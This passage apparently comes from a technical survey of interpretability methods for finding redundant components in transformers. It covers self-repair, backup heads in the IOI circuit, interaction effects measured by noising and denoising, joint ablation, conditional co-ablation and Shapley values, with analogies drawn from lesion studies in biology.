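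Reduced erasure is another source of self-repair. If an early component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7x, the pair contributes 0.3x. Ablating the early component also removes the response to it, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most made up for at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved vary between prompts. For one head of Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of tokens.

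In a takeover, another component starts doing the missing work. This is the only one of the three sources that provides an alternative pathway. Rushing and Nanda speculate that several heads can perform the same task, and that whichever comes first also removes the signal that the task still needs doing. To test this, they gave the backup name movers the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy the name. However, previous-token and induction heads did not seem to be repaired, so this explanation does not cover every kind of head.

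Ablation can also produce internal states that no real text would cause, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may only be a side effect of this. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests the idea in an image model by comparing ablation with random disturbances of the same size and position that are unrelated to what the ablated block computed. Compensation depended on the content of the block, not on the size of the disturbance.

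### Tests on newer models

Later experiments also found compensation in newer language models, and several suggest that much of it already happens before any ablation. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) shows self-repair inside the attention calculation of Gemma-2 2B, two Llama-3.2 models and two Qwen-2.5 models. A head's attention weights add up to one, so reducing the weight on one position increases the weight on others. If another position carries similar information, the head's output may barely change.

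*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng et al., 2026) compared what neighboring layers write to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of ordinary text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, many layers partly reversed what the previous layer had written. When the researchers doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing output, which resembles self-repair. They caution that removal is an extreme intervention and that this effect may have a separate cause. GPT-2, the model in which the IOI circuit was found, does not show the reversal, so it lacks a form of compensation that most of the newer families have.

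Ahmad and colleagues tested whether compensating parts switch on after a loss or respond in proportion to it. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually, from its normal value (+1) through a neutral midpoint (0) to the value for the opposite answer (−1), and measured what later units contributed at each setting. The contributions of 68 of the 81 units followed a sloping line, whereas a dormant backup's contribution would stay flat and then rise. Of these 68 units, 52 opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the results at settings in between.

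Ahmad and colleagues attribute at most 4.5% of the response they checked to normalization, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30%. The difference in interventions may explain the gap, because replacing a signal with its opposite does not necessarily shorten the residual stream vector, as deleting the signal does. Ahmad and colleagues studied a single task and selected units whose output weights favor or suppress words about truth or falsity, so their results do not rule out dormant backups elsewhere.

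The IOI circuit provides the best evidence for backup heads. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers, the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backup heads at their original outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, so their response accounts for part of the repair. About 80% of their growth in importance remained when the researchers froze the normalization. But the contribution is summed over all eight heads, so it does not show how much of the rise comes from new copying of the name and how much from weaker suppression of it.

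### What noising measures

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measure how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the model, but do not try to identify the cause of compensation. The measurement takes four runs for each pair of prompts. In the notation below, the first word in brackets names the prompt the model runs on, and the second names the prompt that supplies the component's activation.

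| Run | Output |
|---|---|
| Clean prompt, nothing patched | Y(clean, clean) |
| Clean prompt, component corrupted (noising) | Y(clean, corrupted) |
| Corrupted prompt, component clean (denoising) | Y(corrupted, clean) |
| Corrupted prompt, nothing patched | Y(corrupted, corrupted) |

Noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE), and denoising the pure indirect effect (PIE). The interaction (INT) is the difference between them:

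NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

INT = NIE − PIE

Noising therefore always measures PIE + INT. In the toy circuit, INT is −1 in the OR case, +1 in the AND case and 0 in the ADDER case. In transformers, an interaction can occur at every layer, because the residual stream carries information around each component to the same nonlinear layers that receive the component's output.

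Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompts used three different names instead of repeating one, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". The table shows some of the results, with each head's rank among the 144 heads in brackets. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9.

| Head | Class | NIE (rank) | PIE (rank) | INT |
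|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 0.294 (12) | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | −0.473 (142) | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 |
| L10H10 | Backup name mover | 0.113 (20) | 0.481 (4) | −0.368 |
| L9H0 | Backup name mover | −0.024 (128) | 0.076 (12) | −0.100 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | 1.214 (1) | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 1.082 (2) | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 |
| L0H1 | Duplicate-token | 0.181 (14) | −0.142 (139) | 0.322 |
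| L10H7 | Negative name mover | −1.249 (144) | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 |

Patching L9H9's clean output into a corrupted run, where nothing else favors "Mary", raises the logit difference by 2.575. Corrupting the same head in a clean run (noising) lowers the difference by only 0.294, about a ninth as much. Corrupting L9H6 even improves the model's score, so ranking heads by noising would place L9H6, a name mover, near the bottom, among the heads that work against the task.

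Noising also under-ranks the four backups that behave like name movers. They rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Denoising instead under-ranks the previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads. All nine are in the top 26 by NIE, but only L5H5 is by PIE. Restoring one of these heads does little in a run where no name repeats and the other heads lack the input they need.

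### Why some tests show no interaction

How much the two rankings disagree depends heavily on the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Correlation of NIE and PIE |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
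| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three new names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first. In the subject–verb agreement task, the corrupted prompt differs from the clean one by a single word, which changes from singular to plural or vice versa.

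Similar prompts hide the interaction because its size depends on two changes multiplied together. Let δ_M be the difference between the component's clean and corrupted outputs, and δ_B the same difference for everything that bypasses it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

where H describes the average curvature of the later computation, meaning how far it departs from a straight-line response. If the prompts become more alike so that both differences halve, and the curvature stays about the same, INT falls to a quarter. PIE falls only to about half, since it depends mainly on δ_M. With close enough prompts, NIE and PIE are almost equal, however strongly the network can compensate for larger changes.

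Using similar prompts does not solve the problem. If the corrupted IOI prompt only swaps the two names, it still contains a repeated name, so the heads that detect repetition should change little. None of the four induction heads then ranks in the top 26 under noising, although one of them, L5H5, ranks second when the corrupted prompt has three new names. The rankings agree partly because the test no longer measures repetition detection.

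Compiled test models also understate the interaction. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so researchers know exactly which components a discovery method should find. It stores each of the program's variables in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching a component can therefore interact with the rest of the model only if an operation combines that component's output with something else that differs between the prompts. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 129 such programs, and in 99 of them INT was practically zero for every component and pair of inputs. A method that ranks components correctly in these models may still fail in a trained network, where components interact much more.

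### Interaction as a diagnostic

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report INT rather than eliminate it. Ranking components by PIE would remove INT, but it would also drop the heads that detect the repeated name. They compare the problem to a medical study in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause a stomach infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones, two results that a single average effect would have hidden. When INT is close to zero, a component's score is about the same whether the rest of the model processes the clean or the corrupted prompt. A large INT means that the score depends on which prompt the rest of the model processes, and ranking components one at a time may miss mechanisms that only joint tests reveal. Measuring INT requires one more patched run per component than noising alone.

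The case for inferring a component's role from its INT is weaker. In the IOI circuit, INT has a consistent sign within most classes of heads, but Wang and colleagues had already identified those classes by other means, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues do not assume that other circuits divide as neatly. S-inhibition heads help the task and negative name movers hurt it, yet both have a positive INT. The averages also leave out large differences between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of PIE across prompt pairs is larger than the average.

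A negative INT does not prove that a head is a backup either. All four backups that resemble name movers have a negative INT, but the effect of three of them hardly changed when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the three name movers together.

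## Removing several components together

Removing two components at once can expose substitutes that single ablations miss. Each test takes only one more run of the network, but the number of combinations grows so fast that researchers have to choose a few to try.

### The interaction between two components

Let E(A) be the output lost by removing component A, and E(A,B) the output lost by removing A and B together. The pairwise interaction is the joint loss minus the two single losses:

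I(A,B) = E(A,B) − E(A) − E(B)

In the toy circuit, its sign separates the three cases:

| Case | E(A) | E(B) | E(A,B) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| ADDER | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The interaction also equals the change in A's effect when B is removed. In the OR case, A's effect rises from 0 to 1. In the AND case, it falls from 1 to 0 because A has no effect without B. INT, from the previous section, subtracts in the other order, so its signs are opposite. This is the only difference between the two measures in a two-component circuit. In a larger network, INT compares a component's effect before and after everything around it changes, while I(A,B) isolates the influence of one partner.

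Vaidyanathan and colleagues used this calculation to find an overlap that nobody had documented. On the greater-than task, ablating MLP 1 of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating MLP 2 lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107. The interaction is +0.216, so each of these MLPs partly compensates for the loss of the other. MLP 0 has negative interactions with MLPs 1, 2 and 3, which is expected if those MLPs depend on its output.

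A positive interaction suggests substitution only if both components help with the task. In the IOI circuit, each S-inhibition head has a positive interaction with each negative name mover, although the two types of head do quite different jobs. The negative name mover L10H7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but by only 0.62 once the S-inhibition head L8H6 is removed. The effect of removing L10H7 therefore changes from −1.25 to −0.62, and the interaction is +0.63 only because a harmful head became less harmful.

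The S-inhibition heads also interact negatively with all nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads (36 pairs). This pattern fits a chain in which the S-inhibition heads pass on what the earlier heads detect.

### Three or more components

Testing pairs can miss redundancy among three or more components. If any one of three components can produce the output alone, removing one or two of them changes nothing, so all the pairwise interactions are zero. Performance drops only after removing all three.

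The Möbius expansion extends the definition to groups of any size. For a group T, add up the losses from removing each group R inside it, with alternating signs:

I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T|−|R|) E(R)

Here |T| is the number of components in T. For three components, this gives

I(A,B,C) = E(A,B,C) − E(A,B) − E(A,C) − E(B,C) + E(A) + E(B) + E(C)

For a single component, I is the loss from removing it. Adding up the interactions of all the groups inside a set, including the single components, gives exactly the loss from removing that set. This works for any network because it only rearranges measured losses.

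Suppose a circuit outputs 1 only if at least two of its three components are active. Removing one component doesn't change the output, but removing two or three lowers it by 1. Each of the three pairs then has an interaction of 1. The triple has an interaction of 1 − 3 = −2, the loss from removing all three components minus the sum of the pair interactions. The −2 corrects for counting the same loss once in each pair, and does not mean that the components need one another.

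*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Roccotelli et al., 2026) gives an example with three input features that provide no information alone or in pairs, but a gain of 1/2 together. One family of pairwise scores gives every pair a zero, and another gives values of magnitude 1/4, half the real gain. Like R, a pairwise score can be zero because redundancy and synergy cancel. *Decomposing Interventional Causality into Synergistic, Redundant, and Unique Components* (2025) therefore splits the effects of interventions into three parts, but the split depends on a definition of redundancy that is still ambiguous.

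The number of runs depends on how large the groups are:

| Ablations | GPT-2 small (144 heads) | Llama 3.1 8B (1,024 heads) |
|---|---|---|
| Single heads | 144 | 1,024 |
| Pairs | 10,296 | 523,776 |
| Triples | 487,344 | 178,433,024 |
| All subsets | about 2 × 10⁴³ | about 2 × 10³⁰⁸ |

Gong and colleagues needed 2.9 seconds on one GPU to ablate every head of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on 48 prompts, and 180 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B. At those speeds, ablating all pairs would take about 3.5 minutes for GPT-2 small and 26 hours for Llama. Ablating all triples would take under three hours for GPT-2 small but about a year for Llama. Testing all pairs is practical, but no increase in computing power will make it possible to test every subset.

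### From losses to a count of pathways

A sufficient set preserves the behavior when all other components are removed. Removing a cut set destroys the behavior. In both cases only minimal sets matter, meaning those that would no longer qualify if they lost any member. The researcher also has to decide how much output counts as preserving the behavior. In the ADDER case, A and B are two separate pathways at a threshold of 1/2, but at any higher threshold they form a single pathway that needs both.

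A cut set must include at least one component from every sufficient set, because any sufficient set left intact would still produce the behavior. If several sufficient sets don't overlap, the cut set needs a different component from each, so even the smallest cut set has at least as many components as there are non-overlapping sufficient sets.

| Circuit | Minimal sufficient sets | Most sets without overlap | Size of smallest cut |
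|---|---|---|---|
| OR | {A}, {B} | 2 | 2 |
| AND | {A, B} | 1 | 1 |
| Two out of three | {A, B}, {A, C}, {B, C} | 1 | 2 |

The two-out-of-three circuit takes two failures to break, but it has three pathways if they can share components and only one if they can't. A researcher who finds that no single ablation breaks a behavior therefore can't conclude that the network has two independent mechanisms. It is safer to infer an upper limit, because the number of pathways without shared components can't exceed the size of any cut set. If removing four heads destroys the behavior, there are at most four such pathways.

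This reasoning assumes that removing more components never restores the behavior. Suppose A and B can each produce the output, D blocks both when active, and C keeps D switched off. Then A alone and B alone are separate sufficient sets, but removing C activates D and destroys the behavior, so C is a cut with only one member.

The IOI task violates the assumption too. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted all 144 heads with their three-name prompts, the logit difference fell by 3.68, but it fell by 4.75 when they corrupted only the 26 circuit heads. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of 1,000 prompt pairs. The intact logit difference is about 3.6 on IOI sentences, so a loss of 3.68 leaves the two names with nearly equal logits, while a loss of 4.75 gives "John" the higher logit.

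The 118 heads outside the circuit account for the difference. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, so they help in that case, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit has been removed. The limit on the number of pathways therefore does not strictly hold for this task, and a set that counts as a cut with the other heads present may not count as one without them.

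### Knocking out groups in the IOI circuit

When Wang and colleagues removed the three name movers together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They also removed whole classes of heads from the circuit after ablating all the heads outside it. To ablate a head, they replaced its output with its average over sentences with three different names.

| Removed from the isolated circuit | Logit difference left |
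|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.62 |
| 3 name movers | 2.11 |
| 3 name movers and 6 of the 8 backups | 0.81 |
| 2 previous-token heads | 1.31 |
| 4 induction heads | 0.97 |
| 3 duplicate-token heads | 0.60 |
| 4 S-inhibition heads | 0.24 |
| 2 negative name movers | 4.07 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Wang and colleagues report that the whole circuit reaches 87% of the full model's score, or about 3.10 rather than 2.62, so small differences between these rows are not reliable. The large differences still show that duplicate-token heads and induction heads aren't substitutes, even though both detect the repeated name. Removing the duplicate-token heads lowers the circuit's score by 2.02, and removing the induction heads lowers it by 1.65. These drops add up to 3.67, which is more than the circuit's entire score of 2.62. Their interaction is therefore negative, as in the AND case, unless removing both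 groups made the circuit prefer "John" by more than a logit. The full model could still contain substitutes for either group outside the circuit.

Removing heads one class at a time can also miss combinations that span classes. Wang and colleagues ran a greedy search that ignored the classes and looked for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. They found sets of heads from different classes whose removal left the circuit's logit difference and the full model's up to 3.09 apart.

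Gong and colleagues compared joint losses with sums of single losses in the full model, this time setting the heads' outputs to zero:

| Removed from the full model | Sum of single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the losses are nearly additive. If each group counts as one component, their interaction is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72, so the substitution is almost entirely between the groups. The intact logit difference was 2.57, so about half of it remains after all eleven heads are removed, and the correct name still has the higher logit on 71% of prompts. The name movers and their documented backups are therefore not a cut set, and some other route must supply the remaining difference.

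### Conditional co-ablation

Wang and colleagues found the backups because they already knew which heads to remove first. Conditional co-ablation, the method that Gong and colleagues propose, turns their procedure into a score:

1. Choose a primary set, here the three name movers.
2. In the intact model, remove each of the other 141 heads in turn and measure how far the logits move.
3. Remove the primary set and record the new logits.
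4. With the primary set still missing, remove each of the 141 heads in turn and measure how far the logits move from those new values.
5. For each head, subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 4.

The size of a movement is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the intact model gave each token. Adding the same amount to every logit counts as zero because it doesn't change any probability. Computing the score doesn't require the correct answer.

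An example from their proof shows why the primary set must be removed to identify its backup. Let the output be q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 if the primary set is present and 0 if it is missing, and b is the activation of a backup, normally 1. Another component, n, also has an activation of 1 but does not affect the output. While q is 1, the output is 1 whatever b is, so removing the backup or n changes nothing, and the output's derivative with respect to either activation is zero. No score based on activations, gradients or ablation effects can then distinguish the two components. Once q is 0, the output equals b, and removing the backup reduces it from 1 to 0.

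Removing three name movers together changes a head's effect by the sum of seven interactions: three with single name movers, three with pairs of them, and one with all three. The method measures this sum in 283 runs over the prompts, while measuring only the interactions with single name movers would take 567. It does not measure the seven terms separately, and they may partly cancel.

Gong and colleagues tested how well various scores rank the eight documented backup heads above the other heads. They measured this with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5.

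| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Effect after removing the name movers, without subtraction | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Conditional co-ablation with matched wrong primary sets | 0.40 |
| Similarity of activity to the name movers, without ablation | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name, without ablation | 0.96 |

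To choose the wrong primary sets, they searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. These groups did worse than guessing, so the method responds to which heads are missing and not just to the amount of damage. The ranking is still quite inaccurate, with only four of the eight documented backups in its top eight.

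The last two rows of the table qualify the claim that backups are hidden in intact models. The proof covers only scores computed for one component at a time, and only perfectly dormant backups. The real backups already resemble the name movers in what they attend to and when they are active, so a researcher who knows the name movers can use that resemblance to find the backups without ablating anything.

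To test whether the selected heads cause the recovery, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the top eight at their original outputs, as they did with the documented backups. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. Freezing the eight heads most similar in activity to the name movers lowered it by 1.97, and freezing eight heads from a gradient-based ranking, none of them documented backups, lowered it by 1.36. The test confirms that the selected heads matter for the recovery, but a large drop isn't enough to identify a head as a backup.

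A further test compares how a circuit and the full model respond to losing the name movers. Gong and colleagues call the difference between the two responses the circuit's incompleteness. It was 0.47 for a circuit without backups and 0.30 for the circuit with the documented backups. Adding the top eight heads to the circuit without backups gave 0.24, slightly better than the documented backups, while adding eight random heads gave 0.50. Here too, a weaker method scored better. Choosing heads by their effect after the removal, without the subtraction, gave 0.18, even though that ranking finds the backups poorly.

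Results beyond the known backups are weaker. Gong and colleagues removed four different groups of heads, using three prompt templates for each. They then froze each remaining head alone to measure how much of the recovery it accounted for. The rank correlation between this measure and their score was positive in 11 of the 12 cases but averaged only +0.123. It was +0.204 for name movers and +0.030 for duplicate-token heads.

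They also tried eight other models, with four induction heads as the primary set. Removing the ten heads the method selected, along with the primary set, did more damage in every model than removing ten random ones. On average the damage was 6.7 times as large, but it was 6.9 times as large when the heads were chosen using a gradient-based score from the intact model.

### Which heads compensate for the name movers

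Gong and colleagues also measured how much each group of heads contributes directly to the logit difference, before and after they removed the name movers:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The backups' contribution rises by 1.11 and that of the other heads by 1.16, so about half of the compensation comes from heads that nobody labeled as backups. One of them is probably the negative name mover L10H7. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that its effect on the logit difference changes from −1.25 to +0.27 when they ablate the name movers, a larger change than that of any backup. Most of this change comes from L10H7 no longer lowering the logit difference, and only 0.27 comes from raising it.

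Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each backup's interaction with the three name movers as a group. The effects below are losses in logit difference from ablating the head.

| Head | Behavior | Effect in intact model | Effect without name movers | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | 0.098 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | 0.127 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | −0.015 | +0.009 |
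| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | 0.274 | +0.097 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | 0.312 | +0.260 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | 0.111 | +0.066 |
| L9H7 | Lowers the logit of "John" | 0.336 | 0.364 | +0.028 |
| L11H2 | Mainly copies "John" | −0.359 | 0.237 | +0.596 |

The first three heads in the table, which all resemble name movers, contribute about as much as before, like parts of the ADDER circuit. L11H2 accounts for more than half of the total increase, although it works against the correct answer in the intact model. This result fits Wang and colleagues' knockouts. When they removed the backups one after another from the isolated circuit, removing L11H2 caused the largest drop, 0.42.

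The two studies' results are closer for the group as a whole than this suggests. The eight effects in the table add up to 0.45 in the intact model and 1.51 without the name movers, close to the rise from 0.57 to 1.68 that Gong and colleagues report. The sums measure slightly different things, since only one includes later heads' responses. The results still differ on which heads compensate.

The choice of intervention may explain part of the disagreement. Gong and colleagues set the name movers' outputs to zero, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with outputs from sentences with three other names. A name mover processing such a sentence still copies a name, though an irrelevant one. Rushing and Nanda hypothesized that a backup stays inactive when an earlier head has already done the copying. If so, a backup might respond when a name mover's output is zeroed but not when it carries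 the wrong name.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the backups still became more active when Wang and colleagues used average outputs, which also preserve the fact that a name mover writes some name. Gong and colleagues repeated their ranking with average outputs and with randomly sampled ones, and AUC stayed above 0.96, although these replacements came from ordinary IOI prompts.

The readouts differ even more. Conditional co-ablation uses all 50,257 logits, and for each of the eight backups, less than 1% of the measured effect lies along the difference between the two names' logits. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured only that difference. A head whose removal mainly changes the scores of other words could therefore rank near the top in the first study and show no interaction in the second.

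Wang and colleagues selected the backups by their direct effect on the logits, which leaves out how later heads respond. If a backup writes more of "Mary" after the name movers are removed, but later heads would make up for its removal, its direct effect rises while its total effect stays the same. Applying both readouts to each head under both interventions would show which of these differences matters.

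Gong and colleagues' data also cast doubt on the word "dormant". As they weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, the average loss from ablating a backup rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and finally 0.104. Ahmad and colleagues found a similar proportional response. If the backups were dormant, the loss would be expected to rise late.

### Choosing what to remove first

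Conditional co-ablation requires the researcher to supply the first set of components. On the IOI task, this set can be incomplete, because starting with one name mover gives an AUC of 0.94, the same as starting with all three. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers lowers AUC to 0.74. In a network that nobody has analyzed, a researcher needs some other way to choose which components to remove together.

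One option is to use gradients, which measure how strongly a small change in a component's weights affects the model's error. Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, trained small transformers with 16 attention heads and four MLPs to sort lists of numbers. Some components, mostly heads in the second of the four layers, had large gradients but seemed unimportant when ablated individually. Removing one lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, but removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

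Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares the joint loss with the average loss from removing one head, not with the sum of the individual losses. The networks averaged about 3.5 such heads. If the joint test removed all of them, the individual losses add up to about 11 points, and the joint loss is four times that. Results also varied widely between training runs. In one run, the average individual loss was 9 points and the joint loss was 14, less than twice as much.

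Accuracy can exaggerate interactions too. Suppose each ablation slightly reduces the correct answer's lead over its rivals. Accuracy stays the same until the lead reaches zero and then collapses, even if the reductions are additive. Part of the effect that Ye attributes to redundancy could arise this way, and repeating the test with logits would help separate the two explanations.

Researchers can also group heads that are active on the same examples. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) recorded how sharply each head focused its attention on each of 2,000 examples and clustered heads that tended to focus sharply on the same examples. Xu then ablated a cluster and compared the damage with that from ablating five random sets of heads of the same size. Clusters from two language models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, passed this test on both artificial sequences and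 natural text.

In OLMo 1B, removing a cluster of five heads from the first layer raised the model's loss, a measure of prediction error, by 1.85 on the artificial sequences. Removing all 16 heads in that layer raised it by 1.78. Xu concludes that the other 11 heads contribute almost nothing or are redundant with the five. They might also do slight harm once the five are gone, which would be another case where removing more components helps. The evidence is weak because the intact model predicted only 1% of these sequences correctly.

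On natural text in Pythia 1B, ablating the cluster lowered the correct token's logit far more than ablating the random sets did, but the difference in loss was much less clear. Xu takes this as a sign that later parts of the model rebuild some of the missing output. A simpler possibility is that the logits of competing tokens also fell, since an equal drop in every logit leaves the loss unchanged.

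The method failed in OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many specialized subnetworks, called experts. Clear clusters appeared only after Xu sorted the examples by which experts they used. These clusters matched known types of heads better than clusters from randomly grouped examples did, but ablating the selected heads improved the model's predictions.

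## Shapley values and measures of interaction

Conditional co-ablation depends on which components the researcher removes first. The Shapley value avoids that choice by averaging what a component adds over every possible combination of the other components. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in the 1950s as a fair way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In a neural network, the members are components and the earnings are the network's score on a task.

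### Credit over every order

The calculation starts from a network with all n components ablated and restores them one at a time:

1. Put the components in some order.
2. Restore them in that order and record the score after each step.
3. Credit each component with the change in score at its own step.
4. Repeat for all n! orders and average each component's credits.

A coalition is the set of components that are active in one run. Let v(C) be the score with coalition C active, and let Cᵢ be the coalition that is already active when component i comes back. The Shapley value of i is

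φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Cᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Cᵢ)]

where the sum runs over all n! orders. A component is equally likely to come first, last or anywhere in between, so coalitions of every size have equal weight in total.

Four axioms single out this formula, because no other way of dividing the score satisfies them all:

- **Efficiency:** the values add up to the score of the full network, counted from the score with everything ablated.
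- **Symmetry:** two components that add the same amount to every coalition get the same value.
- **Null component:** a component that never adds anything gets zero.
- **Additivity:** if the score is the sum of two other scores, each value is the sum of the corresponding two values.

By symmetry, two exact copies always get equal values. The reverse does not hold, as the toy circuit makes clear:

| Case | Credit if A comes first | Credit if A comes second | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
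|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| AND | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| ADDER | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Symmetry makes the values equal and efficiency makes them add up to 1, so no other values were possible. In a larger circuit, ten components that can each produce the output alone get 0.1 each, and so do ten components that are all necessary. Shapley values therefore divide credit among components but do not show how many pathways can produce the output. They do improve on single ablation in one way, by giving credit to both components of the OR circuit, which single ablation scores at zero.

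Dividing each group's interaction in the Möbius expansion equally among its members also gives the Shapley value. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) stops at pairs, giving each attention head its own term plus half of each pair term that includes it. If any one of three components is enough for the task, this shortcut gives each of them 0 instead of 1/3. The study also calculates its terms from the entropy of the heads' attention patterns on 500 math problems, not from ablation, so its scores describe how the patterns vary and overlap, not how the heads affect the answer.

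### Estimating the value from a sample

Ten components can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so researchers usually sample orders at random and average over those. The estimate is unbiased, and quadrupling the number of orders halves its typical error. Each order takes about one run per component. At the speeds Gong and colleagues measured for single ablations, 1,000 orders would take about 48 minutes for the heads of GPT-2 small and 50 hours for those of Llama 3.1 8B.

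A thousand sampled orders can be enough to estimate Shapley values, though some networks may need more. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* compared results from 1,000 and 10,000 sampled orders in a model of brain regions and found a correlation of 1 between them.

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) added two shortcuts for estimating Shapley values. When a coalition is so small that the network no longer works, Ghorbani and Zou count the next component's contribution as zero without running the network. They also stop sampling a component once it is clear whether it is among the most important. Each shortcut cuts computation roughly tenfold. In SqueezeNet, a small image network, the second shortcut reduced the samples needed for most components from around 100,000 to under 10,000 and left the ranking almost unchanged.

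### Lesions in worms and yeast

Neuroscientists and geneticists used the method before machine learning researchers did, under the name multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis. They could not perform every combination of lesions. *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* (Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues, 2005) reanalyzed experiments in which a laser had destroyed sensory neurons of the worm *C. elegans*. The experiments covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations of eight neuron pairs. A statistical model predicted the results of the rest. On held-out experiments, it explained 65% to 80% of the variance, depending on the chemical used to attract the worms. One pair, ASE, contributed most for every attractant. Another, ASH, had a negative value, so on average the worms found the attractant more easily without it. Later work linked ASH to avoiding toxic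 chemicals.

Kaufman and colleagues also studied how well yeast survives ultraviolet light when different combinations of five DNA repair genes are missing. They computed the Möbius expansion and kept only its largest terms, which gave this formula for survival:

RAD18 × (0.26 REV3 + 0.17 RAD24 + 0.12 ELG1 + 0.20 REV3·RAD24 + 0.15 REV3·ELG1 + 0.10 RAD24·ELG1)

Each gene counts as 1 if present and 0 if missing. Without RAD18, every term in the formula is zero. RAD18 is therefore a cut set with one member, and any two pathways share at least that gene. Its Shapley value is only 0.425, compared with 0.247 for REV3, 0.185 for RAD24 and 0.143 for ELG1, because the credit for each term is divided among all the genes in it. The Shapley values therefore don't reveal that RAD18 is a bottleneck, although the list of interactions does.

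Lesion studies in people still use the method. *Analysis of clinical anatomical correlates of motor deficits in stroke* applies it to 150 brain areas and adds an element called "rest of the brain" to account for contributions from tissue outside those areas.

### A connection that matters only because of another

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single lesions with Shapley values in a small network they had evolved to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. Removing neuron 0 with all eleven of its connections had little effect, but removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other connection. Single lesions therefore suggested that the neuron was unimportant but one of its connections was essential.

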